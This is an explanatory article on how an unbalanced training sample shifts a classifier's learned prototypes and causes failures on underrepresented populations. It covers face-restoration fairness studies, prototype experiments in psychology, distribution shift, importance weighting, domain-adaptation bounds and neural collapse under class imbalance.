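# How a Training Sample Biases a Classifier's Prototypes, and Why Recognition Fails on Other Populations

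## What a learned prototype is, and what it means for the data to shift

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a set of categories. For example, it might label a photograph "cat" or "dog", or a chest scan "healthy" or "pneumonia". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn their categories from labelled examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. During training, the network forms an internal summary of each category, often called a prototype, which depends on the examples in the training sample. A population is a source of inputs with its own statistical regularities, such as faces from one region or scans from one hospital. If most of the training examples came from one population, the network may classify even damaged or unusual inputs from that population well and still fail on clear inputs from another.

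Suppose engineers train a network on mostly European faces to restore damaged photographs, then give it a photograph of a face whose lower half is hidden by a scarf. If the face is European, the visible eyes and brow resemble many in the training sample, and the network can supply a plausible mouth and jaw. If the face is Southeast Asian, the network still fills the gap from what it learned, and the result is likely to look too European. Researchers call this filling-in "pattern completion".

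Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, ran a similar test, with blur in place of the scarf. They shrank photographs of faces to 16 by 16 pixels, which destroys most of the detail, and had five restoration methods rebuild each face at 128 by 128. They trained every method twice, once on FairFace, which has about 87,000 faces spread roughly evenly over seven racial categories, and once on a subset of about 20,000 in which more than 80% of the faces are labeled "White", to imitate the share in a widely used collection of celebrity photographs. A separate program then classified the race of each restored face. For one method, called DDRM, it assigned 68% of the test faces to the wrong race after training on the skewed set, compared with 36% after training on the balanced one. All five methods restored white faces faithfully even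 when trained on the skewed set. The errors were worst for Southeast Asian and Indian faces, which were also the rarest in that set.

The racial mix may not explain the whole gap, since the skewed set was also less than a quarter of the size of the balanced one. The choice of method matters a great deal too. The error of another method, posterior sampling, barely changed (33% against 31%). A test with almost no information in the input is perhaps more telling. The researchers averaged all the test faces of one race and shrank the average to 4 by 4 pixels, so that nobody could tell the race. After training on the skewed set, the methods turned these images mostly into white faces. Balanced training did not always remove the bias. One method, PULSE, then produced almost only Southeast Asian and Latino faces. *FLUID* (2025) reports similar faults in a newer face-editing network trained on celebrity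 portraits, which sometimes "whitens" minority faces, gives infants adult features and simplifies faces behind glasses or jewellery.

### Feature space and the nearest prototype

A classifier, like a network that restores images, first turns an image into a list of numbers, often several hundred. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a feature space, or embedding. Training adjusts the classifier until images with the same label are close together and images with different labels are far apart. Distance in the space then measures similarity, at least for images like those in the training sample.

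A prototype is the point in feature space that represents a category, usually the average of the category's training examples. For example, three training examples at (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 3) have their prototype at (2, 3), which is not itself one of the examples. A nearest-prototype classifier gives a new input the label of the closest prototype. If f(x) is the point for input x and p_c is the prototype of category c, the classifier picks the c with the smallest distance between f(x) and p_c.

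This rule tolerates a good deal of damage to the input, such as a scarf covering part of a face. The scarf changes some of the numbers and so moves the point, but the label stays correct as long as the point is nearer to the right prototype than to any other. An uncovered face from another population can be more likely to get the wrong label, because the average of a skewed sample lies close to the population that supplied most of it. On its own, the rule also gives every input the label of the nearest prototype, however far away that prototype is.

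### The dot patterns of 1968

The idea of a category as an average has a long history in psychology. Its best-known experimental support comes from Michael Posner and Steven Keele's *On the Genesis of Abstract Ideas* (1968). *The genesis and use of exemplar vs. prototype knowledge* (Robbins, Barresi and colleagues, 1978) describes how such experiments work. The experimenter creates a prototype by placing nine dots at random in a 30-by-30 grid, then creates distorted versions of it by moving each dot a random, usually small, amount. The distortions of one prototype make up a category. Participants learn to sort the distortions of several prototypes under the right labels without seeing the prototypes. Then they sort a mixture of old distortions, new distortions and the prototypes.

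*The prototype effect in face recognition* (Cabeza, Bruce and colleagues, 1999) reports that Posner and Keele's participants sorted the unseen prototypes as fast and as accurately as the patterns they had studied, and better than other new patterns. The participants put an average they had never seen in the right category, though people often retell this as recognising it. In later experiments that tested memory, participants did wrongly report having seen the prototype before. According to the abstract of the 1968 paper, which Psychology Software Tools reproduces, the more varied the patterns that participants had memorised, the better they sorted highly distorted new ones.

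People may not actually compute an average. Someone who remembered the studied patterns and compared each new pattern with them would also do well on the prototype, because it resembles the studied patterns more than another new distortion does. Posner and Keele tried to rule out this explanation by including new patterns that were, on average, as far from the studied ones as the prototype was. But they measured distance by counting steps along the grid. Robbins and colleagues thought straight-line distance was more appropriate, and by that measure the prototype was closer.

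Robbins and colleagues then tried to separate the two kinds of knowledge. They taught students to sort eight patterns into two categories, then swapped the labels of half the patterns. A student who knew only the categories should make as many mistakes on the unswapped patterns as on the swapped ones. Immediately after training, 67% of the mistakes were on the swapped patterns, which suggests that the students remembered particular examples. When the swap came one or three days later, the mistakes were evenly split, although the students could still sort the patterns. So memory for the details seems to fade while more abstract knowledge remains. A brain-imaging study with the same kind of dot patterns, *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations*, reports both kinds of representation within a single task.

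Knapp and Anderson (1983), in *A Theory of Categorization Based on Distributed Memory Storage*, showed how a simple network could produce both kinds of behaviour. In their model, all the examples alter the same set of connections, so their traces add together. After many randomly chosen examples, the individual quirks largely cancel, and the network responds most strongly to the average pattern, even if that pattern was never among its inputs. After only a few examples, the quirks remain, and the response depends on how closely a new input resembles particular examples. Their human participants behaved the same way with small and large sets of dot patterns. The network learns the average of its training examples, which may differ from the average of the whole category.

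The two accounts make different predictions. *Categorization*, an article on animal cognition, points out that a new item can come arbitrarily close to a single averaged point but can never be close to all the stored examples at once. This difference matters less for the problem of skewed samples. If a sample has few examples from some population, its average lies far from that population, and a memory of the sample holds few examples to compare that population's members with.

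### Naming a category and identifying a person

People use the word "prototype" for several things. The one described so far is the class average, but many classifiers never compute it. The last layer of a typical network instead stores a list of numbers, called a weight vector, for each category. To score a category, the network multiplies each number by the corresponding feature of the input and adds up the products, usually with a constant. It then chooses the category with the highest score. The weight vector acts as a prototype because inputs whose features point in the same direction score highly, but training doesn't necessarily place it at the class average. Class averages and weight vectors are both used to decide which category an input belongs to, such as "face" or "car".

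In psychology, "prototype" can also mean an average face. Tim Valentine proposed in 1991 that people store the faces they know as points in a "face space", with dimensions such as face shape or hair length. In one version of the theory, an average face sits at the centre, and the mind encodes every other face by its direction and distance from that centre. The average face is a reference point for telling individuals apart and doesn't represent any particular person. It depends on the faces a person has seen, which is one proposed explanation of the other-race effect, the difficulty people have in telling apart faces from a less familiar racial group.

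Finally, a face recognition system stores a template for each person it has to recognise, consisting of the features of a reference photograph, such as the one in a passport. To verify an identity, the system compares a new photograph with one template and accepts the match if the two are similar enough. To identify an unknown person, it searches a database of templates. It can do both tasks for people who were not in the training sample.

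In category recognition, a skewed training sample moves the prototype directly, because the prototype is learned from that sample. A template comes from the person's own photograph, so the skew affects it through the feature space. Features that separate the faces of the majority group (the population that supplies most of the training sample) may take nearly the same values for different people in a minority group, which supplies the least.

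Experiments on people suggest that an average summarizes one face under small changes well, but summarizes several people's faces poorly. Cabeza and colleagues showed participants photographs of men's faces with the eyes, nose and mouth moved slightly up or down. Participants never saw the unmoved original, but they later rated their confidence that they had seen exactly that picture at about 8.5 out of 9, higher than for the versions they had seen. When the researchers blended different faces by computer, the effect began to disappear once the versions differed as much as the faces of separate people do.

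Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2024), in *Fairness Under Cover*, tested identity verification on partly hidden faces. They trained networks on uncovered photographs of people from four groups, which they labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. One training set held 7,000 people from each group, and the other followed the make-up of the world's population. They then tested the networks on pairs of photographs, one uncovered and the other with masks, sunglasses or similar objects pasted on. African faces lost the most accuracy in every network and at both levels of covering. In one network trained on the balanced set, covering faces raised the standard deviation of accuracy across the groups from 1.07 to 1.92 percentage points, but lowered the ratio of the highest group error rate to the lowest from 1.56 to 1.29. Whether covering faces made the system less fair therefore depends partly on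 the measure. Accuracy losses differed between groups even when each had the same number of people in training, so the training mix (the share of the sample that comes from each population) cannot fully explain the differences.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on. The difference can be in how often each kind of input occurs, written p(x), in which label goes with a given input, written p(y|x), or both.

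In a subpopulation shift, the training and test data contain the same groups in different proportions. In the restoration experiment, for example, white faces made up more than 80% of the skewed training set but one seventh of the test set.

If a group is missing from the training sample altogether, its members are out-of-distribution inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car built for the European market that encounters a Chinese road sign. It adds that a network may fail to learn a sign that appears in only a few training images, so there is no sharp line between a rare group and an absent one.

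In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the labelling rule, p(y|x), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision system that learns from daytime images and then has to work at night. The brightness and contrast are different, but pedestrians are still labelled as pedestrians. Fog, a failing camera or a biased choice of training images can also cause covariate shift.

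The relation between features and label can also change. A program that learned in Germany to read a nod as "yes" will make mistakes in Bulgaria, where a nod traditionally means "no", and more German video would not help. Spurious features cause a related problem, because they go with the label in the training sample but not in general. If nearly every cow in the sample stands on grass, a network may rely on the grass and fail to recognize a cow on a beach, even though everyone agrees that it is a cow.

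Real cases tend to mix these kinds of shift. A hospital in another country may have a different scanner, older patients and doctors who use a different threshold for calling someone ill. Identifying which kinds are present is still useful because the remedies differ. For example, engineers can give more weight to a group that is rare in the sample, but not to one that is absent from it.

### Why held-out accuracy misleads

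The standard check on a classifier is to set aside a random part of the sample before training and measure accuracy on it afterwards. This is a good test of whether the network has merely memorised its training examples, but it cannot reveal a failure on another population, because the held-out part has the same composition as the rest. Hodge and colleagues note that developers often assume the training data, the test data and the data in use all follow one distribution. Held-out accuracy predicts performance in use only to the extent that this assumption is true.

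Held-out accuracy can be much higher than accuracy on a new population. Suppose a team collects 10,000 photographs, 95% of them from a majority group, and sets aside 1,000 at random for testing. The classifier is right on 98% of the majority group and 60% of the minority group, so its held-out accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 96%. If a customer then uses it in a place where everyone belongs to the minority group, its accuracy is 60%. A larger held-out set would only measure the same 96% more precisely. Held-out testing can miss reliance on spurious features for the same reason. If the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, so do the cows in the held-out photographs, and a classifier that relies on the grass can still score well.

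Measuring accuracy separately for each group would expose the gap, and many researchers now report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst. In this example, though, the held-out part contains only about 50 minority faces, so the estimate for that group is uncertain by about 14 percentage points in either direction. Laszkiewicz and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on 200 faces from each of the seven categories. If they had drawn the test faces at random from their skewed set, more than four in five would have been white, the group that every method restored well. They could balance the test set only because FairFace has race labels, which CelebA and FFHQ, two standard datasets for training networks that generate faces, lack.

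## Theory: how the mix of a training sample moves a class average

The position of a class average depends on how much of the sample each population supplies. Suppose that a category contains K groups, that the examples of group k have the average μ_k in feature space, and that group k supplies a share π_k of the category's training examples. In a large sample, the prototype of the category is then

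p = π_1 μ_1 + π_2 μ_2 + … + π_K μ_K

The formula follows from adding up the n training examples group by group. Group k contributes about n π_k examples, which sum to about n π_k μ_k, and dividing the total over all groups by n gives the formula. It does not depend on the sizes of the groups in the world.

A population in which the groups have different shares, q_k, has a different average. With two groups, the distance between the prototype and that population's average is

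|π_2 − q_2| × |μ_2 − μ_1|

or the error in the mix times the distance between the groups. This formula does not contain n. A finite sample adds a random error of about σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the feature, so a hundred times as many examples make the random error ten times smaller. They do nothing about the error from the mix.

### A worked example

Suppose each input has a single feature. Category A has a majority group with mean 0 and a minority group with mean 3, and category B has mean 5. Values in both groups and in category B follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. If 95% of the training examples of A come from the majority group, A's prototype is at 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. B's prototype is at 5, so the nearest-prototype rule puts the boundary halfway between them, at 2.575.

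The classifier mislabels a member of the majority group only if the member's value is more than 2.575 standard deviations above the group's mean, so it recognises 99.5% of the majority. The minority group's mean is on the wrong side of the boundary, and the classifier recognises only 33.5% of that group. Accuracy on A in a held-out part of the sample is still 0.95 × 99.5% + 0.05 × 33.5%, or about 96%.

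With 100 training examples of A, the prototype typically lands about 0.12 away from the skewed position of 0.15, and with 10,000 it lands about 0.012 away. A balanced sample would put it at 1.5. The gap of 1.35 between these two positions doesn't depend on sample size, so collecting more data in the same way only brings the prototype closer to 0.15.

The table compares the skewed sample with two alternatives: a balanced sample, and a separate prototype for each group of A.

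| Representation of A | Prototype | Boundary with B | Majority recognised | Minority recognised | B mislabelled as A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype, 95/5 mix | 0.15 | 2.575 | 99.5% | 33.5% | 0.8% |
| One prototype, 50/50 mix | 1.5 | 3.25 | 99.9% | 59.9% | 4.0% |
| One prototype per group | 0 and 3 | 4 | over 99.9% | 84.1% | 15.9% |

One way to estimate how much each cause contributes is to add the minority's error rate to B's. The sum is 67 percentage points with the skewed sample, 44 with the balanced one and 32 with separate prototypes. By this measure, 23 points come from the mix and 12 from using a single prototype. The remaining 32 come from overlap between the minority group and B. The two bell curves cross at 4, so no other boundary on this feature can lower the sum further. Only another feature would help. Someone who minded mistakes on B more than mistakes on the minority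 group would weight the two error rates differently, and might even prefer the skewed classifier.

How many errors a single prototype causes also depends on where the groups lie. Here the minority lies between the majority and B, so moving the prototype towards the minority adds no errors for the majority. If the minority's mean were 10 instead of 3, the balanced average of A would be 5, the same position as B. No training mix could then make a single prototype work for both groups, which is why some repair methods give a category several prototypes.

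Networks that learn weight vectors instead of class averages are affected in much the same way, because training reduces their average error on the sample. If A and B are equally common, the boundary that makes the fewest mistakes on the 95/5 population is at about 2.71, where the classifier recognises 38% of the minority. The minority is such a small part of the sample that a boundary can misclassify most of it and still have the lowest average error. With a balanced mix, the best boundary moves to about 3.65, where the classifier recognises 74% of the minority and mislabels 9% of B.

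Classifiers that compare new inputs with stored examples can fail in the same way. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) simulated this with TabPFN, a network that labels a row of a table by giving weights to labelled training rows and adding up the weights for each label. Two majority groups each supplied 45% of the training rows, and two minority groups each supplied 5%. TabPFN put 97% of the weight on rows from the same group when labelling a typical majority row, but 23% when labelling a typical minority row, so other groups' labels largely decided the minority row's label. On a test set with groups of equal size, accuracy averaged about 66% across the groups but was about 31% for the worst group.

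Kim and colleagues also give a formula for how a fixed classifier's error changes when it is used on a population with a different mix. With two groups, the change in overall error equals the change in the minority's share times the difference between the two groups' error rates. In the worked example, moving to a population where every member of A belongs to the minority raises that share by 95 points. The groups' accuracies differ by 66 points, so accuracy on A falls by 0.95 × 66, or about 63 points, from 96% to 33.5%.

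### When the mix does not matter

If the two groups have the same average in feature space, |μ_2 − μ_1| is zero and the training mix does not affect the prototype. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, proved a similar result for networks with a fixed feature space. They compare two classifiers that use the same features but were trained on samples with different mixes. They assume that, among inputs with the same label, the two groups' probabilities of falling in any region of feature space differ by at most ε. The two classifiers' accuracies on either group then differ by at most 2ε plus the difference in their overall accuracy.

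The guarantee is useful only for groups that nearly coincide. For the two groups in the worked example, ε is 0.87, and the theorem places no limit on the change. In practice, though, the researchers found that separation predicted the effect of the mix fairly well. They trained a network to tell odd digits from even ones, with the digits coloured red or green, and then retrained its last layer on different mixes. Accuracy on red digits was about the same whatever their share of the sample, but accuracy on low digits dropped sharply as they became rarer. To tell odd from even, the network must distinguish individual digits, so it keeps high and low digits apart in feature space, but it can ignore colour.

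The same contrast appeared in medical images. A chest X-ray network was equally accurate on older patients whether its training sample contained no older patients or only older patients. A skin-lesion network was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its training sample had none from that source. Alloula and colleagues penalised separation during training to test whether it causes this sensitivity. Separation fell by about 13%, and the slope of accuracy against a group's share of the training sample fell from 0.01 to 0.00. The slope fell as predicted, but it was so small to begin with that the drop is weak evidence that separation is a cause. The broader finding is a reason not to infer that a classifier is biased from a lopsided training sample alone.

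### Importance weighting

When the mix does matter and the right mix is known, it seems natural to correct the arithmetic by counting some examples more than others. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, analysed the standard way to do this. Each training example x gets the weight

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x)

where p_use(x) is how common such an input is in the population of interest and p_train(x) is how common it is in the training sample. An input that is three times as common in use counts three times. The average weighted loss on the training sample is then an average of p_train(x) × w(x) × loss(x) over all inputs. The p_train(x) cancels, leaving the average loss in the population of interest.

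Engineers who know each example's group can use the ratio of group shares, q_k/π_k, instead. To imitate a 50/50 mix in the worked example, they would weight majority examples by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and minority examples by 0.5/0.05, or 10. The weighted prototype is at 0.05 × 10 × 3 = 1.5, as it would be with a balanced sample. However, the weighting increases random error. If there are 1,000 examples of A, the 50 from the minority carry half the total weight, and the usual formula gives an effective sample size of only about 190 equally weighted examples.

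*Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) notes that subpopulation shift, a change in the mix of groups, calls for weights specific to each group. Shimodaira's formula weights by input and assumes covariate shift, in which the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. A change in the mix of groups can alter that probability. In the worked example, suppose A and B are equally common. Of the inputs with the value 3.5, 12% belong to A when the minority makes up 5% of A, and 58% do when the minority makes up half of A. Weighting the first sample by input alone would leave the figure at 12%. Weighting by label would not help either, because A and B are equally common before and after the change. Label weights suit label shift, in which categories become more or less common but the inputs within each category are distributed as before.

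If a group is absent from the sample, its π_k is zero, so the ratio q_k/π_k is undefined and there are no examples to weight. Weighting by input can make the problem worse. Without the minority group, the worked sample would contain about twelve members of B for every member of A near the value 3, where minority inputs are most common. Giving that region more weight would mostly strengthen the association between minority inputs and the label B.

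Weighting is also unnecessary in some cases. Shimodaira showed that, for large samples, the density ratio is the best weight when the model is too simple to express the true labelling rule, and equal weights are best when the model can express it. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024) proved that when the model can express the rule, no method can beat unweighted training by more than a constant factor. In their example of fitting a straight line to n training examples, moving the mean of the inputs by a distance a adds an error proportional to a²/n. More data from the old population can therefore sometimes overcome a shift in the inputs, but it can't remove the error in a class average.

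Ge and colleagues argue that modern networks are large enough for this favourable case to hold approximately. But even a network that can express the right rule has to learn it from the sample. Their error formula requires the training sample to carry information about every parameter of the model, and the sample carries none about a parameter that matters only for an absent group. The labelling rule must also be the same in both populations, and in the worked example it is not. For models that are too simple, they show that unweighted training can converge to the wrong answer however large the sample is, while weighted training finds the best one available. Their guarantee for weighted training requires the weights to be bounded, which again rules out populations with inputs that the sample lacks.

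### A bound on error in a new population

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on how badly a classifier trained on one population, the source S, can do on another, the target T. Let h be any classifier from a family that the engineers have chosen in advance, such as all classifiers with a single boundary. With probability at least 1 − δ,

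error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½ d(S,T) + 4√[(2v log 2m + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ

The term error_S(h) is the error on the source population, which held-out testing estimates.

The divergence d(S,T) compares how often two classifiers in the family disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. It is twice the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs of classifiers. The divergence is large if two classifiers that agree on nearly all source inputs can disagree on many target inputs. In that case, the source examples give little reason to choose between them. Engineers can estimate the divergence without class labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better that classifier does, the larger the estimated divergence.

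The square-root term allows for error in estimating the divergence from m unlabelled inputs from each population. The VC dimension, v, measures the family's flexibility as the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. For single-boundary classifiers that always put the same label on the left, v is 1. If δ is 5%, the term is then about 0.19 with 10,000 inputs from each population and 0.02 with a million. It is the only term that reliably shrinks with more data of the same kind.

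Finally, λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the family can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier in the family does well on both populations, so a good fit to the source is no reason to expect a good fit to the target. Measuring λ requires labels from the target population.

In the worked example, let A and B be equally common, and let the target population contain only minority members of A. The skewed classifier's error on the source is 2.3%. Half the divergence is 41 percentage points and λ is 22 percentage points, so the bound on the target error is about 66% even with unlimited data. The actual target error is 34%. The bound holds, but it is not useful here because random guessing would be wrong only half the time. It is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for predicting the error.

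*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out that the bound, unlike importance weighting, does not require the two populations to share any inputs. A group that is absent from the sample can still be close to it by this measure if any two classifiers in the family would label most of the group's members the same way.

When a few labelled target examples are available, Ben-David and colleagues consider training that minimises α times the error on target examples plus (1 − α) times the error on source examples. The difference between the populations then contributes at most (1 − α)(½ d(S,T) + λ), which shrinks to zero as α approaches 1. But a higher α relies more on the small target sample, which has a large random error, so the best value is usually between 0 and 1. In their tests on sentiment classification of texts, intermediate values did better than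 training on either population alone or weighting all examples equally.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no algorithm can, in general, do without a small divergence or a small λ, even if it studies unlabelled inputs from the new population.

The argument starts from points spaced evenly along a line. The odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, are the source population, and the even-numbered points are the target population. The points are so close together that no single-boundary classifier can tell the populations apart, and the divergence is tiny. Suppose the even-numbered points all have the label 1 in one world and 0 in another. The labelled source sample and the unlabelled target sample are the same in both, so an algorithm cannot distinguish the two worlds. Any answer that is right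 about a target point in one world is wrong in the other. The two error rates therefore add up to 100%, and the algorithm is wrong at least half the time in at least one world.

Assuming covariate shift does not help, because the populations share no points and one labelling rule therefore covers both in either world. A similar construction shows that a small λ is not enough when the divergence is large. If λ and the divergence are both small, the 2010 bound guarantees success even for ordinary training on the source.

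The same paper describes two cases, one where importance weighting corrects a classifier's errors and one where it causes them. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all have the label 1 except those between 0.7 and 0.9, which have the label 0. The classifier predicts 1 to the left of a single boundary and 0 to the right. Ordinary training puts the boundary at 0.7 and so misclassifies the inputs between 0.9 and 1. If the target inputs all lie in that last range and also have the label 1, ordinary training gets every one wrong, while importance weighting moves the boundary to 1 and gets every one right. If the target labels are 0 instead, the results are reversed. The training data and the unlabelled target inputs are identical in the two cases, so an engineer can't use them to decide whether to apply weights.

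Collecting more data may not be a practical fix. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the populations are related. They also describe settings in which unlabelled inputs from the target population provably help.

These are worst cases. Neighbouring points in a real feature space seldom have opposite labels, and Ben-David, Luu and colleagues note that transfer between populations clearly works in practice for animals, people and machines. It works because some assumption about how the populations are related is true. A network trained on European faces can find the eyes in an Asian face because eyes sit in much the same place in both. It is a separate assumption that the features that distinguish two Europeans also distinguish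 two Vietnamese people, and only labelled photographs of Vietnamese people can test it.

### Are imbalance, spurious correlation and unfairness the same problem?

Researchers mostly study skewed samples, spurious features and unfair treatment of groups separately. Mehta (2025) proposed in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* that these problems can be equivalent, so that a repair developed for one would also work for another. Mehta measures bias by how much a classifier's prediction reveals about an input's group (or a spurious feature) once the true label is known. If two problems have nearly the same bias and their inputs overlap enough, the theory predicts nearly the same worst-group accuracy for both.

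It also gives a formula for converting between spurious correlation and imbalance. Suppose grass appears behind 95% of the cows in a sample and 5% of the camels. The strength of the correlation, α, is the difference, 0.9. If cows and camels are equally common, the equivalent imbalance is (1 + α)/(1 − α), which here is 19 to 1.

Within a single dataset, spurious correlation is another way to measure group imbalance, since a 95 to 5 split is already a ratio of 19 to 1. Kim and colleagues show more generally that if a spurious feature agrees with the label in a majority group with share ρ and contradicts it in the rest, its correlation with the label is 2ρ − 1. Putting that into Mehta's formula gives ρ/(1 − ρ), the ratio of the majority to the minority. Kim and colleagues also prove that as ρ rises, the minority's error can't fall relative to the majority's, provided that training finds the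 smallest possible average error.

The exchange rate is exact only when the feature's frequencies in the two categories add up to 100%. If grass appears behind 50% of cows and 1% of camels, α is 0.49 and the formula gives about 3 to 1, but the sample has 50 cows on grass for every camel on grass.

The larger claim, about different problems, is harder to defend because Mehta's measure detects differences between groups but not errors that all groups share. A classifier that is always right has zero bias by this measure, because its prediction adds no information beyond the true label. A classifier that tosses a coin also has zero bias, but its worst-group accuracy is 50% rather than 100%. Requiring the inputs to overlap doesn't help, since both classifiers could have the same inputs.

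Mehta reports that the theory predicted the difference in worst-group accuracy to within one percentage point for six pairs of datasets, but several of those pairs don't meet the theorem's conditions. One matches CelebA's photographs of faces with Adult Income, a dataset for predicting income, although the theorem requires both problems to have the same kind of input. Mehta gives the observed difference for this pair as 3.7 points, but the paper's results for ordinary training are 47.2% on CelebA and 71.2% on Adult Income, a difference of 24 points. Another pair matches coloured digits at a correlation of 0.95 with an imbalance of 10 to 1, although the formula gives 39 to 1 for that correlation.

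Even if the two imbalances had equivalent effects on accuracy, they would need different repairs. If the only problem is that cows are rarer than camels, giving every cow more weight corrects the proportions. But if cows on beaches are rare among cows, giving every cow more weight also strengthens the link between grass and cows, so the engineers need to know which cows were on the beach.

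## Theory: what becomes of class averages inside deep networks

The formulas for a skewed average assume a fixed feature space. A deep network learns its feature space and its prototypes together, so training can move the groups as well as their average. If training brought the majority and minority members of a category to the same point, the mix of groups in the training sample would not affect the prototype, and any failure on the minority would need another explanation.

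### Neural collapse

Engineers often go on training a network after it has labelled every training example correctly, because the loss also depends on how confident the network is and can still fall. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied the features during this late phase. They trained 480 networks, covering three standard designs and seven image datasets, and examined the most accurate one for each combination. Four regularities appeared together, which they named neural collapse. ("Class" is the usual word for a category in this literature.)

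- The training examples of each class move to nearly the same point, the class average.
- The class averages spread out evenly around their common centre. All are equally far from it, and the angle between any two is the same and as wide as possible. For C classes its cosine is −1/(C − 1), so three averages sit 120 degrees apart and ten sit about 96 degrees apart.
- The weight vector of each class points in the same direction as the class average.
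- The network gives each input the label of the nearest class average.

The nearest-average rule follows from the other three regularities. If h is the feature vector of an input and μ_c is the average of class c, both measured from the common centre, the squared distance between them is

|h − μ_c|² = |h|² − 2 h·μ_c + |μ_c|²

The term |h|² is the same for every class, and so is |μ_c|², because the averages are equally far from the centre. The nearest average is therefore the one with the largest h·μ_c. Since the weight vectors point along the averages, the last layer also gives that average's class the highest score.

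Papyan and colleagues checked the rule on test images too. As training went on, the share of test images that the network did not assign to the class with the nearest training average fell towards zero. So a deep network can end up behaving like a nearest-prototype classifier without being designed as one. The extra training also raised test accuracy in 18 of the 21 combinations, although the median gain was about a third of a percentage point. But the test images came from the same population as the training images, and every class had the same number of examples.

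### When some classes are much smaller

Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, asked what happens when class sizes differ. Since nobody can solve the equations of a full deep network, they kept only its last layer. Their Layer-Peeled Model treats the features of every training example as numbers that training can choose freely, within a limit on their size. It looks for the weight vectors w_k and features h_k,i that minimise

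(1/N) × the sum of the losses on all N training examples

while the average of |w_k|² stays below one limit and the average of |h_k,i|² stays below another. The limits stand in for weight decay, a penalty on large weights that engineers commonly add to the loss. When all classes are the same size, the best solution is exactly neural collapse.

When class sizes differ, the large classes contribute most of the loss. Because vector lengths are limited, the model reduces the loss most by separating the large classes, and little by separating the small classes from each other. As the ratio R of large to small class size grows, the angle between the weight vectors of the small classes shrinks, and in the numerical solutions it reaches zero at a finite ratio. Fang and colleagues call this minority collapse, though their proof covers only the limit in which R grows without bound. Beyond that finite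 ratio, the network gives all the small classes the same probability, whatever the input.

They tested the prediction on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and dogs. Seven classes kept all 5,000 training images each, and the other three kept 5,000/R. In a standard 13-layer network called VGG13, the weight vectors of the three small classes merged at close to the predicted ratio, once the researchers had set the model's two limits from the trained network's weights. Stronger weight decay made them merge sooner. The researchers also measured the effect on accuracy in a similar experiment on pictures of clothing, with seven classes of 6,000 images and three of only six. One network correctly classified 17% of test images from the small classes, and another 5.5%. Random guessing among the ten classes would give 10%.

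The merger depends on the penalty as well as the ratio. Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022), in *Imbalance Trouble*, showed in the same kind of simplified model that when the penalty is weak enough, no finite ratio makes the vectors merge. For ten classes, half of them small, and a vanishingly weak penalty, their formula gives an angle between the weight vectors of two small classes of 96 degrees when all classes are the same size, 70 degrees at a ratio of 100 to 1, and 48 degrees at 1,000 to 1. According to *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (2023), the small classes merge when the strength of the penalty exceeds √n_B/N, where n_B is the number of examples in each small class and N is the size of the whole sample. Halving the penalty would therefore let classes a quarter of the size stay separate for the same N. Simulations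 matched the threshold.

A network can still fail on new images when the vectors stay separate. Thrampoulidis and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with five classes of 5,000 images and five of 50. It learned to label virtually all the training images correctly, which would be impossible if the small classes had merged. On new images, it was wrong about 10% of the time for the large classes and 98% of the time for the small ones. At the same ratio, the error on small classes was 29% for pictures of clothing and 6% for handwritten digits. The ratio alone is therefore a poor predictor of the error on a small class, since fifty examples can be enough to learn to recognize a digit but too few for a dog.

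Averaging the loss within each class and then across classes restores the regular geometry. This amounts to weighting every example by one over the size of its class. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used this loss in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* and proved that its minimum has evenly spaced class averages, with each weight vector on its own class's average, however unequal the classes are. Every class needs at least one example. If several classes have none, their weight vectors merge.

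The proof applies to training examples when the loss is at its minimum, and the geometry that minimizes the loss may not give the best accuracy on new inputs. Fang and colleagues had already tried a method similar to this weighting, repeating each image from a small class up to 1,000 times. In their clothing experiment with five large and five small classes, repetition raised one network's accuracy on the small classes from 20% to 57%. But repeating the images 1,000 times, which made the classes equal in size, never gave the best result.

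### Rare groups inside one class

A sample can have classes of equal size and still be badly skewed within them. Suppose it contains as many faces as cars, but 95% of the faces are European. Averaging the loss within each class would change nothing, because European faces would still make up 95% of the average for "face". This kind of imbalance within a class makes a classifier fail on another population, and results about small classes don't automatically apply to it.

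If collapse were complete, all the training faces would sit at one point, so the average of the European faces and the average of the Asian faces would coincide. The prototype would favour neither group, whatever their proportions in the training sample, and the network could fail on Asian faces only by putting new ones in the wrong place.

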